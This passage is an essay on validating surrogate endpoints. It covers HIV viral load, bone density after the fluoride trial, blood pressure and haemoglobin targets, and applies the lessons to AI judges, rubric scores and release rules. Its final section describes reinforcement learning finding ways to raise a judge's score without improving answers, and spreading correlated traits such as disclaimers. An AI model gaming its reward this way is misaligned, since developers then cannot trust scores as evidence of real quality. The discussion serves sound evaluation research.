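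In July 1997 an FDA advisory committee agreed that viral load could support full approval. A fall over 24 weeks would be enough for accelerated approval, while full approval would require suppression for at least 48 weeks. The committee also wanted to see CD4 counts change in a consistent direction. It had a practical reason to decide quickly, because combination treatment had made AIDS-related illness much less common, and trials counting illnesses and deaths were no longer feasible for every new drug.

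This evidence was less complete than the breast cancer analysis of disease-free survival because Murray and colleagues pooled the treatments for most of their analyses, so they mainly measured an individual-level association. The case for viral load also depended on biology. The virus causes the disease and the drugs stop it from multiplying, so they act on the cause, although they can still have harmful side effects.

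CD4 counts also predict which patients with HIV will fall ill, and interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, raises them by making the cells multiply. But *Incomplete Immune Recovery in HIV Infection* reports that adding interleukin-2 to standard HIV drugs gave patients no clinical benefit in two trials with 5,806 patients in total. The same CD4 count seems to be worth more to a patient when it results from suppressing the virus than when it results from interleukin-2.

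Regulators came to trust viral load so much that the FDA told companies to stop seeking accelerated approval for HIV drugs, according to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes HIV Drug Development Guidance*. Canada's drug review accepted the marker in every HIV submission covered by *Surrogate outcomes*. The statistical evidence for viral load is uneven, however. A physician's blog post, *using surrogate markers for disease* (2024), describes a meta-analysis in which reducing viral load below 200 copies per millilitre was strongly associated with avoiding AIDS or death at 48 weeks, but reducing it below 50 was not.

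### How rare this evidence is

Cancer researchers have validated a few other surrogates at the trial level, including relapse-free survival after surgery for melanoma and metastasis-free survival in localised prostate cancer. Outside cancer, the broadest check is *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). This JAMA study is the source of the earlier figure that 22 of 37 markers had no published meta-analysis. For the other 15, the researchers found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Only 59 pairs had a reported correlation or R², and only 10 of those had any result that counted as strong, which the study defined as an R² of at least 0.72.

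The FDA listed 17 of the 22 markers without a meta-analysis as suitable for full approval, rather than only provisional approval. Some of the 22 may hardly need a meta-analysis. For example, carbon monoxide in the breath, which is listed for drugs that help people stop smoking, is close to a direct measure of whether the person has smoked.

FDA officials replied in a letter to JAMA that the agency considers much more than published meta-analyses. Joseph Ross, who co-wrote the study, told Precision Medicine Online in *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* that the FDA should then publish the evidence it uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that officials once described meta-analyses as the usual minimum for full approval, but now cite a range of sources, including biological mechanisms. Without access to the unpublished analyses,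 outsiders can't tell how many of the 22 markers are well supported.

A published validation study may endorse a surrogate without evidence that validates it. In *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 91 studies of the most common surrogate in cancer research. In 47 of them, the authors concluded that progression-free survival was a good surrogate. Only 24 of the 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, a lower threshold than the JAMA study's, and 15 reported no figures that supported their conclusion. Three of the 15 had analysed a single trial. Only 11 of the 91 studies tested the surrogate at both levels.

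Researchers who run the trials also seldom discuss whether their surrogate has been validated. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006. Of the 107 reports with a surrogate as the main endpoint, only about a third discussed validation. Without that discussion, it is harder for readers to allow for the fact that surrogate trials tend to report larger benefits, 46% larger in the comparison described earlier.

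### The smallest gain that predicts a benefit

Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect to work out how large an effect on the surrogate a drug company needs, which R² doesn't measure. Belin and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome.

Suppose that in past trials, each 10% reduction in the risk of progression went with a 5% reduction in the risk of death on average, and that nearly all results fell within 15 percentage points of that line. A new drug that reduces progression by 20% should reduce deaths by about 10%, but the plausible range runs from a 5% increase to a 25% reduction. For a drug that reduces progression by 30%, the range runs from no change to a 30% reduction. The threshold is therefore 30%, and a company whose drug has a smaller effect on progression would still need to count deaths.

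The threshold rises if results scatter more widely around the line. It also rises if the line is flatter, because each unit of improvement in the marker then predicts less benefit to the patient. If the threshold is larger than any effect a drug could plausibly have on the marker, the surrogate is useless for approving drugs, even if the association is statistically significant. Only 19 of the 91 studies that Belin and colleagues reviewed reported a threshold.

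### What developers usually check

Schultzberg applies the trial-level test to AI products and distinguishes it from three other checks that a team might mistake for it.

| Level | What the team asks | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | Does the judge agree with people about each answer? | Answers labelled by people |
| Across systems | Does the score rank different models as people do? | Benchmark results and people's preferences |
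| Single user | Within one experiment, does the change affect users only through the score? | Score and outcome for the same user |
| Trial | Do changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more? | Many past changes, with both effects measured for each |

Developers mostly collect the evidence in the first two rows. They usually can't check the third, Prentice's criterion, because the judge scores answers to a fixed set of test questions while the outcome concerns real users.

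Coding is one field where researchers can measure both a score and a later result for the same piece of work. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked small models to write software tests that would catch a known bug. A judge used a five-part rubric to rate how each model had gone about the task. The researchers then applied the real fix, which neither the model nor the judge had seen, to find out whether the test had caught the right bug. The tests did so in 208 of 1,255 attempts.

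Given one successful attempt and one unsuccessful one, the largest judge scored the successful one higher about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But a developer already knows whether the test ran and what it cost to produce. Adding the judge's score to that information raised the rate of correct rankings by only 5 percentage points, and by only 2 once the developer also counted simple things such as how many files the model had read. Adding the smaller judges' scores made no clear difference. So the largest judge's scores carried some information about the real result of a single attempt, but the experiment doesn't show whether a change that raised the scores would lead to more working tests.

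### Why success at one level doesn't guarantee the other

Schultzberg proves that the single-user and trial levels are independent by constructing a case in which each holds without the other. In the first, every change to the product raises the score by either 1 or 2 points, and a user's outcome depends only on the score and on chance. Prentice's criterion therefore holds in every experiment. But the value of a point differs between experiments:

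| Effect on score | Value of each point | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a change that raises the score by 2 points is as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1, so the team can't use the score to decide which changes to release. The example is artificial, but a milder version is easy to imagine. One change might raise a support agent's score by adding instructions that customers need, and another by adding background that makes those instructions harder to find.

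In the opposite case, each change has exactly the same average effect on the score as on the outcome, so the score perfectly predicts which changes will help. But for any single user, the score is a noisy measure of what the change did. Two users with the same score can still have different expected outcomes if one received the new version and the other the old, which violates Prentice's criterion. A team that insisted on the criterion would reject this score, even though it is ideal for predicting which changes will help.

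### A rule for releasing, testing or rejecting

Schultzberg's release rule is the surrogate threshold effect with a limit on risk. The team collects past changes for which it has both a change in the judge's score and an A/B test of the outcome. From these it estimates the chance that a new change brings no benefit, given its measured gain in score, *x*:

$$P(\text{no benefit} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right), \qquad m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

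Here *m(x)* is the predicted effect on the outcome, and *v* is the variance of the true effect around that prediction. The average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome are *μ<sub>S</sub>* and *μ<sub>Y</sub>*. *Ω<sub>SS</sub>* is the variance of the true effects on the score, *Ω<sub>SY</sub>* is their covariance with the effects on the outcome, and *σ<sub>S</sub>*² is the noise in the new measurement. Φ converts the result into a probability, assuming effects follow a normal distribution. More measurement noise flattens the line, which pulls every prediction towards the average effect on the outcome.

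In the customer-support example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 percentage points on average and the share of problems solved by 0.05. The trial-level R² is 0.6, and the team accepts a 10% risk of being wrong about whether a change helps. The formula then gives these results:

| Measured gain in score (points) | Predicted gain in problems solved (points) | Chance of no benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
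| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| 2.00 | 0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% | Release |

The team releases any change that gains at least 2.94 points, rejects any that loses at least 3.02, and runs an A/B test on the rest. It can release about 14% of changes and reject 6% without a test, so four in five still need one. With an R² of 0.9, higher than the result for disease-free survival, the release threshold falls to 1.85 points, but 57% of changes still need a test. With an R² of 0.3, 97% of changes need a test.

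The rule limits how often the team releases a useless or harmful change, but not how harmful the change may be. A change with a 5% chance of making things much worse can pass. That may be acceptable for a support agent, where the company can reverse a bad release within weeks, but a developer of medical software would also need a limit on the size of the harm. The rule also uses the measured gain without correcting for errors in it, so it can lead to a wrong decision if the judge is less accurate on the new version.

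### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the method on a public archive of headline experiments from Upworthy, a US media site. In each experiment, the site had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Schultzberg kept one headline change per experiment and dropped experiments with faulty randomisation or too few readers, which left 183 changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get.

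Gains in clarity barely predicted gains in clicks, with a trial-level R² of 0.023. Measurement noise can't explain the low value, because the estimate is already corrected for it. Without the correction, the analysis would have found about 68% of the true value. The release threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so under the rule every change went to an A/B test.

This is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks. A headline that reveals everything may give readers less reason to click, and a judge that predicted clicks directly might have done better. The result shows that the rule can block every release when the score has no demonstrated value. A team looking only at the judge's precise ratings might have released something anyway.

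Headlines are also a much simpler product than an AI agent. The better test is a company's own record of judge scores and business results. Schultzberg cites a 2026 conference paper by Gupta and colleagues as work that compares the two across released versions of customer-support agents at a service with about 100 million users. For a trial-level R², the number of comparable versions in such a record matters more than the number of customers who used each one.

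### Can software companies run enough tests?

An optimist could argue that medicine's main difficulty in testing surrogates is a shortage of trials. The meta-analyses in the JAMA study included a median of 18.5 trials, and a trial can take years. A large software company can run hundreds of A/B tests in that time, so it could measure the relation between score and outcome much more precisely than cancer researchers can.

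Schultzberg's simulations partly support this. They limit useless or harmful releases to 5%, use an R² of 0.6, and draw all the changes from one class.

| Past tests | Average rate of useless or harmful releases | Share of simulated companies above the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

A few hundred tests are therefore enough to make the rule fairly dependable under these conditions, although one unlucky simulated company released useless or harmful changes 16.8% of the time.

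These tests have to be large. In the customer-support example, each A/B test measures the outcome with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If about 60% of customers' problems are solved, that precision requires roughly 53,000 problems for each version, or 21 million for 200 tests. A big consumer company can manage that, but a hospital or law firm that uses AI cannot. Smaller tests would make the relation look weaker than it is. Even at this size, half of the variation in measured outcomes is noise, and an analysis that didn't correct for it would give an R² of 0.24 when the true value is 0.6.

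Combining changes of different kinds to reach a large number of tests can also make a score look like a better surrogate than it is. Suppose a company's prompt edits tend to make both the score and the outcome worse, while its switches to new models tend to improve both. Within each class of change, the score may not predict which changes work best, but when the classes are combined, the points form two clusters on a rising line. In Schultzberg's example, two classes that each have an R² of zero have an R² of 0.81 when combined. In a simulation where the score predicted the outcome well in one class and poorly in the other, the company applied the rule from the combined data to the weaker class, and 10.6% of its releases there were useless or harmful, about twice the limit of 5%.

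Analysing each class of change separately quickly removes the advantage of having many experiments. The part of the Upworthy archive that Schultzberg analysed began with 4,873 experiments and ended with 183 usable changes in ten classes of 9 to 27 each. Each class therefore had about as many changes as a medical meta-analysis has trials. The class that matters most for rubric rewards is probably smaller still, because one large training run costs as much as hundreds of prompt edits.

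A company may also overestimate R² if it ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check of the score. The usual correction for noise can then turn a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1. If the judge scores the same conversations that supply the outcome, errors in the score and the outcome may be correlated, and the same 0.6 can look like 0.86 or more. The company can fix the first problem by also testing some changes with poor scores, and the second by using separate conversations for the judge. Hidden differences between changes are harder to deal with. When a fifth of the simulated changes followed a weaker relation between score and outcome, the estimate of the overall R² was almost correct, but 26% of releases were useless or harmful, above the limit of 10%.

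The optimist's argument is most convincing for products like customer support, where the company learns the outcome within a week. But such a company can also test each change directly, so the score mainly saves it some tests. For medical advice, legal work or research, developers can't collect hundreds of past changes with known outcomes. They could use the relation between scores and outcomes from a field with faster feedback, but Schultzberg's rule assumes that the new change comes from the same class as the old ones. The same gain in score may improve outcomes by very different amounts when the task is solving billing complaints and when it is advising a patient with chest pain.

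## Why a surrogate that held for one treatment can fail for the next

People with denser bones break them less often, and doctors can measure density with a quick X-ray scan, so in the 1980s bone density looked like a safe surrogate for fractures. Then a drug raised spinal bone density by about a third, but the women who took it broke more bones than those on placebo. The FDA still accepted bone density as a validated surrogate in 2025. That decision is consistent with the earlier result because the two concern drugs that change bone in different ways.

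### Fluoride

In a four-year trial published in 1990, doctors randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures to take either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Both groups also took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10 to 12% at two sites near the hip joint.

| New fractures | Fluoride | Placebo |
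|---|---|---|
| Spine | 163 | 136 |
| Elsewhere | 72 | 24 |

Chance could explain the difference in spinal fractures, but not in other fractures. The scans did show one warning sign, a 4% fall in density in the shaft of a forearm bone. A trial that scanned only the spine would have missed it.

A third of the women did not complete the trial. Kanis, Mallette and colleagues argued in a letter to the journal, *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, that the trial's design may have magnified fluoride's risks and minimised its benefits. However, Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed the fluoride trials together in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and found that fluoride increased spinal density without reducing spinal fractures. Higher doses increased fractures elsewhere. A lower dose might therefore have avoided some of the harm, but there was no sign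 that it would have reduced spinal fractures.

Later laboratory work found the reason, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Bone gets its hardness from crystals of the mineral hydroxyapatite. Fluoride replaces part of each crystal and turns it into fluorapatite, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. A density scan measures the amount of mineral, so it can't detect this brittleness.

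### What the pooled trials added

The body constantly breaks down old bone and builds new bone. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown or stimulate the building without changing the chemistry of the bone mineral, so there is good reason to expect the extra density to make bones stronger. But a company can't infer from this whether a 3% gain in density will prevent a tenth of fractures or half of them.

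A group of academics started the SABRE project in 2013. The University of California, San Francisco, where one of the project's leaders works, reports that the group collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, run by about 15 companies. Treatments that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. For spinal fractures and for fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of bone density had a trial-level R² above 0.65.

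The mechanism gave a reason to treat these drugs as one class and to leave fluoride out, and the pooled trials showed how large a fall in fractures to expect from a given gain in density within that class. Relying on either alone would have been unsafe. Doctors in the 1980s also had a plausible mechanism for fluoride, since denser bone is usually stronger. And someone who applied the relation from the pooled trials to fluoride, which produced large gains in density near the hip, would have wrongly predicted a large fall in fractures.

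The FDA's announcement of the qualification specifies postmenopausal women, a hip scan and a 24-month interval, but no class of drug, so a drug like fluoride has to be caught at an earlier stage. According to IFP, before a company tests a drug in people, it must now show that bone density and strength go together in at least one validated animal model. IFP writes that fluoride would fail this test.

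A sceptic could object that any surrogate looks good if its supporters can call each failure an exception afterwards, and the explanation for fluoride did come after the bad result. Animal testing is a fair answer because it can check a treatment in advance. Researchers can measure how much force it takes to break a treated bone, which directly tests the doubtful link between density and strength without waiting for patients to fall.

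Even for drugs in the right class, bone density predicts only fractures. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women over a 12-year programme. The drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it after a later safety analysis found more strokes among women taking it. A bone density trial with 500 to 1,000 people would probably have missed the increase.

SABRE's leaders told IFP that the slowest part of their 12-year effort was gathering existing data, which companies had sold, merged or licensed to one another. They had about $2 million for the whole effort. AI developers who wanted to pool their A/B tests would face a similar problem. No single company does many large training runs of the same kind, and each has commercial reasons to keep its results private.

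### Blood pressure

Blood pressure is a stronger surrogate than bone density because it has held up across very different drugs. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, used it as the standard example of a well-accepted marker. Lowering high blood pressure does not improve how a patient feels or functions that day, but trials had shown that it reduces strokes and heart attacks. Companies with a new blood pressure drug therefore had to show only that it lowered blood pressure.

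Some of these drugs make the kidneys remove salt and water, some slow the heart, and others relax the blood vessels. Later pooled analyses, covering hundreds of thousands of patients, found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg prevents about a fifth of major cardiovascular events, with broadly similar results for the main types of drug. Because drugs that act so differently produce similar benefits, the pressure itself probably causes much of the damage.

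ALLHAT, a large American trial, showed a limit to using blood pressure as a surrogate. It compared an old diuretic, chlorthalidone, with several newer drugs, including doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels. The organisers stopped the doxazosin arm in 2000. Patients on doxazosin had about as many heart attacks as those on the diuretic, but somewhat more strokes and about twice as much heart failure. Their systolic pressure was only 2 to 3 mmHg higher, which might account for some of the extra strokes but is too little to explain a doubling of heart failure.

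Every patient in the ALLHAT comparison took an active drug, so the trial doesn't show that doxazosin is worse than no treatment. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, also removes excess fluid, the most visible sign of heart failure, so it may have hidden some cases. Blood pressure is probably a mostly sound surrogate for whether a drug prevents strokes and heart attacks. It is less reliable for choosing between two drugs that lower pressure about equally, or for outcomes such as heart failure that also depend on fluid retention. AI developers usually face the harder task of choosing between two working options, since they compare a new version with an old one that already works.

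### When care changes around the marker

Ellenberg warned that a marker suited to one type of treatment may fail for another that works differently. Ellenberg worried less about tumour shrinkage, because any cancer drug has to stop the tumour growing if it is to help. But in advanced colorectal cancer, a measure of tumour growth later became a weaker surrogate too.

Buyse and colleagues compare two analyses of progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in this disease. In 10 older trials with 1,744 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00). In 22 more recent trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). During the older trials, patients whose cancer had progressed could receive only fluorouracil-based chemotherapy. Later patients had more effective options.

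An invented example shows why this matters. A new drug delays progression by two months, both before and after better follow-up treatments arrive:

| Months | Until progression | From progression to death | Total survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier care, old drug | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Earlier care, new drug | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Later care, old drug | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Later care, new drug | 8 | 18 | 26 |

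The same delay extends survival by 17% under earlier care and by 8% under later care. If patients on the old drug switch to the new one once their cancer progresses, they may live as long as those who started on it. If this happened to the same degree in every trial, the points on the graph would still lie close to a line, though a flatter one. But treatments after progression differ between trials, which scatters the points and lowers R².

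The drugs under test also changed. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, note that the strong relation came from trials of chemotherapy alone, and that it was weaker in an analysis that added targeted drugs. Follow-up care improved and the mix of drugs widened in the same years, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much each contributed to the weakening.

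A rubric score can lose value in the same way even if the rubric, the judge and the model don't change. Suppose patients start checking an AI system's medication advice with a pharmacist before acting on it. Wrong doses in that advice then cause less harm, so a model change that corrects them prevents less harm than it would have before patients started checking.

### What counts as a treatment class for AI

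Researchers can start from chemistry and biology when they define a class of drugs. AI teams have labels such as "prompt edit" and "new model", but they have much less theory for predicting which changes will share the same relation between score and outcome. Yet the release rule assumes that the next change belongs to the same class as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the rule's strongest assumption.

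The assumption may break when a developer starts rubric training from a new base model. A weak model might gain points by learning to name the right diagnosis, while a stronger one that already does so might gain them by adding detail. An extra point would then reflect a different kind of improvement in each model.

A rubric score that tracks quality under one training method can fail to do so under another, even when the rubric and the judge stay the same. Wang and colleagues' two science models differed only in their training before reinforcement learning, and the answers selected for regrading had similar scores. But when the judge stopped crediting empty claims, only the model that had first imitated example answers lost about half its score. A developer who had used the other model to learn how much quality a point represented would have greatly overestimated this model.

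Unlike a drug, a model in reinforcement learning also changes at every step. Its score may rise in the first hundred steps because it adds facts it had been leaving out, and later because it adds more disclaimers. This can happen even if training doesn't find the judge's mistakes. A developer who validates the score on an early version has evidence about that version, and has to decide how far into training the evidence still applies.

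### How mixing classes creates an association

The previous section mentioned an example in which Schultzberg combines two classes with no association and gets an R² of 0.81. The arithmetic is short. Changes in one class lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and changes in the other raise both by 3. Within each class, the effects on score and outcome have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Combining the classes adds 3² = 9 to both variances and to the covariance, so

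$$R^2 = \frac{9^2}{(1+9)(1+9)} = 0.81$$

From that association, a team learns only that the second kind of change tends to beat the first, which it probably already knew. Schultzberg regards the usual validation of AI benchmarks as the extreme case of this problem. Models from different years differ so much that a benchmark may rank them in the same order as users would and still not help a team decide whether this week's training run improved on last week's.

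Mixing different kinds of change can also hide a good surrogate. Schultzberg's simulation, mentioned earlier, combined a class of changes resembling prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and a class resembling model switches, with an R² of 0.02. The combined R² was 0.27, which describes neither class. A rule fitted to the combined data released 9.8% of the changes in the weaker class without an A/B test. A rule fitted to the weaker class alone required a 13.5-point gain in the score and sent every change to a test.

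Schultzberg suggests two checks. A team can fit a separate line to each class and test whether the slopes differ. It can also leave some past changes out of the fit, predict their results, and see whether the predictions are right on average. Both checks need many changes in each class.

Papanikos and colleagues developed a compromise for medical trials. Each class has its own line, but the model treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for a class with few trials relies partly on the other classes. Suppose the slopes in established classes average 0.8 and typically vary by 0.2, while a new class has an estimated slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each source by its precision gives the new class a slope of 0.68. This is sensible if the low estimate was due to chance, but if the new class really is different, as fluoride was, pulling its slope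 toward the average hides the difference.

A second version of the model therefore lets the data influence whether the estimate for one treatment class uses information from the others at all. In colorectal cancer, the methods gave more precise estimates of the relation between the surrogate and the final outcome. Neither version helps much with a class that has no trials, because the prediction then comes entirely from the other classes.

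### Rubrics that go out of date

A rubric records what its author thought, at the time, a good answer should contain. A 2005 rubric for a question about type 2 diabetes could reasonably have given a point for mentioning rosiglitazone. After European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, the same rubric would have rewarded advice that a European doctor could not follow. An answer based on current guidance would have lost the point, and a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would have made this mistake every time.

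This kind of ageing is fairly easy to fix, because a developer can search for criteria that cite a changed guideline. A rubric can also age while every criterion remains correct. Suppose it gives 5 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point for each of three minor details, each of which appears in half of all answers. If an old base model gets the diagnosis right half the time, the diagnosis accounts for 89% of the variation in scores between answers (assuming that answers meet the criteria independently). If a new base model gets it right 98% of the time, that share falls to 40%. Training rewards differences in score, which now come mostly from the details.

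New judge versions, prompts or criteria can also change how much of a true gain appears in the score, and Schultzberg calculates the effect. In the customer-support example, if that fraction varies by about 20% around its average, independently of the changes under test, the trial-level R² falls only from 0.60 to 0.58. With 50% variation, it falls to 0.47. Variation that is related to the kind of change is more serious, because it can make the measured relation too strong or too weak. This can happen if a company updates its judge whenever it adopts a new base model.

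Nobody seems to have measured how quickly rubrics become outdated. A developer could roughly estimate this by taking a sample of old rubrics, asking experts to write new ones for the same tasks without seeing the originals, and checking whether both versions rank recent answers in the same order.

### Testing a calibration on new systems

A developer can test whether a score still means the same thing for a new system. Landesberg and Narayan did this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out anonymous models. They used answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to fit a calibration that predicts GPT-5's label (from 0 to 1) from a small judge model's score. They then checked whether the calibration's predictions were right on average for four other systems.

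| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | passed |
| Same model, different prompt | passed |
| A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | passed |
| A system set up to give poor, confusing answers | failed: predictions 0.31 too high |

The third result is encouraging because it suggests that a larger model from the same family can belong to the same class. The failure is less informative, because the system was deliberately confusing and few developers would release one like it. A more realistic failure came from a test on short programs, where answers were checked by running the code. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the calibrated predictions were too high by 0.065.

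For this check, Landesberg and Narayan recommend only 50 to 200 labels per system. If labels typically differ from predictions by 0.2, 100 labels are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.04. That would easily reveal an error of 0.31, but confirming an improvement of 0.02 would take far more labels. A system can also pass because errors cancel out, for instance if the calibrated scores are too high for long answers and too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately when this matters.

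One of their experiments is especially relevant to a model that improves during training. They changed the share of positive cases in the calibration data to 30% but kept it at about 51% in the test data, and the estimates came out 0.14 too low. A simple example shows why. A judge passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 30% of answers are good, then 63% of those that pass are good, as are 10% of those that fail. If the model then improves until half its answers are good, half will pass. The old calibration estimates that about 36% are good (0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 10%), missing most of the improvement.

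Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity avoided this error, because those rates don't depend on how many answers are good. But this correction was less precise than the calibration. When the two shares matched, its typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the calibration. A developer could reasonably use the calibration to compare similar systems and this correction to follow a model through training.

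The same kind of check would work for real-world outcomes only if someone recorded them for each new system.

### Treatments without precedent

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* gives a general argument for this need for outcomes. It concerns experiments in which a language model predicts how people would respond to two versions of a product, and researchers adjust the predictions using data from real people. The adjusted result is right if two conditions hold. The first is that the model's prediction, treated as the marker, meets Prentice's criterion among people with the same characteristics. The second is that predictions relate to real responses in the same way in the new experiment as in the data used for the adjustment.

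Researchers can test the first condition on past treatments, for which they have real responses. A failure refutes the condition, but a pass doesn't show that it holds for a treatment that affects people in a new way. To check that, researchers would have to try the new treatment on people, the experiment they hoped to avoid. The paper concludes that experiments that skip this step are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend for truly new treatments, where a substitute for testing would be most useful.

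The paper's simulation is a poor illustration of how a surrogate can fail for a new treatment, though the argument rests on logic and doesn't need the simulation. A calibration fitted on two old treatments missed the effect of a new one by 0.14, or about 19% of the true effect of 0.72. On the old treatments, where the true effect was 0.30, it missed by 0.12, or 40%, so its proportional error was smaller on the new treatment.

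An experiment with Upworthy's headlines suggests that familiar treatments are a much easier case. In 417 tests that compared a question headline with one that wasn't a question, the questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's unadjusted predictions recovered 39% of that effect. The two most flexible adjustments recovered 62% and 68%, and chance could explain the remaining gap. The researchers also fitted the adjustment on earlier tests and applied it to later ones, when the audience and the site had changed but the treatment was still a question headline. The two sets of data overlapped by only about 18%, yet the error in the effect was at most 0.013 percentage points.

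Taken strictly, the argument would rule out every surrogate, because every new drug or training run differs from earlier ones in some way. Regulators still accept bone density for new drugs because they consider a drug that slows bone breakdown much less novel than one that alters the mineral. AI developers have to make similar judgements with less science to rely on. They can probably treat a familiar rubric with a few changed weights as part of an old class, but not a new way of training a model to do research, for which the results that could show whether the surrogate still holds may take years to arrive.

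For cases in between, the paper recommends a small pilot with real people, and a larger one if the treatment is more novel or a wrong decision would have worse consequences. A pilot can be far smaller than a full trial and still catch a serious failure. The fluoride trial had 202 women, while a typical fracture trial has at least 10,000. That was enough to show that denser bones were breaking more often, because these women already had fragile spines and the harm was large.

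## What changes when the measure becomes the target

A drug stays the same throughout its trial, whatever the blood tests show, but reinforcement learning changes a model at every step to make high-scoring answers more likely. A drug may happen to improve a marker without helping patients, whereas training finds ways to raise the score without improving the answers and then reinforces them.

Training also acts directly on the individual-level association between answers and scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form:

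$$\text{change in a trait's share} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{trait},\,\text{reward})}{\text{average reward}}$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers end with a disclaimer. Those answers get an average reward of 0.60 and the others get 0.50, so the overall average is 0.52. The covariance between having a disclaimer and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. If training scales each group's share in proportion to its average reward, the share with disclaimers rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points.

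The calculation is the same whether the disclaimers earned the points or were just more common in careful answers. *Trait Hitchhiking* tested this with small models by giving each answer a hidden quality that determined its reward and a trait that was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative, closely matching the equation's predictions, but it could not spread if no answer had it.

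A doctor who notices that healthier patients take vitamins can test whether vitamins improve health before prescribing them. Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that regularly accompanies a high score more common, without first testing whether the behavior caused the score.

### Treating patients to a target number

The nearest medical equivalent is a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment until a marker reaches a target. Healthy kidneys produce a hormone that stimulates the body to make red blood cells. Patients with failing kidneys produce too little of it and become short of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Manufactured versions of the hormone correct this and reduce the need for transfusions. Because patients with higher haemoglobin also tended to live longer, many doctors thought it made sense to aim for a nearly normal level. Three large trials tested higher targets:

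| Trial | Patients | Higher target compared with | Results (higher target first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 with heart disease, on dialysis | Red cells at 42% of blood volume, against 30% | 183 deaths, against 150 |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 with kidney disease, not on dialysis | Haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL, against 11.3 | 52 deaths, against 36 |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes and kidney disease | Haemoglobin of 13 g/dL, against placebo unless it fell below 9 | 412 deaths, against 395; 101 strokes, against 53 |

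The investigators stopped the first two trials early. The evidence on deaths alone is inconclusive, but the higher target didn't save lives in any of the three trials, and chance can't plausibly explain the strokes in TREAT.

In both arms of the 1998 trial, patients who reached higher red cell levels were less likely to die, but aiming for a higher level seemed to make outcomes worse. A later analysis of the CHOIR trial suggests that dosing could explain this. Doctors who treat to a target keep raising the dose for patients who respond poorly, and high doses were associated with worse outcomes. Poor responders were also sicker, so the analysis can't show how much of the harm came from the dose.

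The ACCORD trial tested the same approach with blood glucose in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The marker was HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over about three months. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive group and 7.0 to 7.9% in the standard group, combining drugs as needed. Within a year, the median was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, when 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher in the intensive group (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

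Low glucose alone probably did not cause the excess deaths. In a later analysis, they occurred among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. Another trial, ADVANCE, lowered HbA1c to about 6.5% in its intensive group of more than 5,000 people, and 498 of them died, compared with 533 in the control group. ADVANCE lowered glucose more gradually and in somewhat different patients. How doctors lowered glucose seems to have mattered at least as much as the level they reached.

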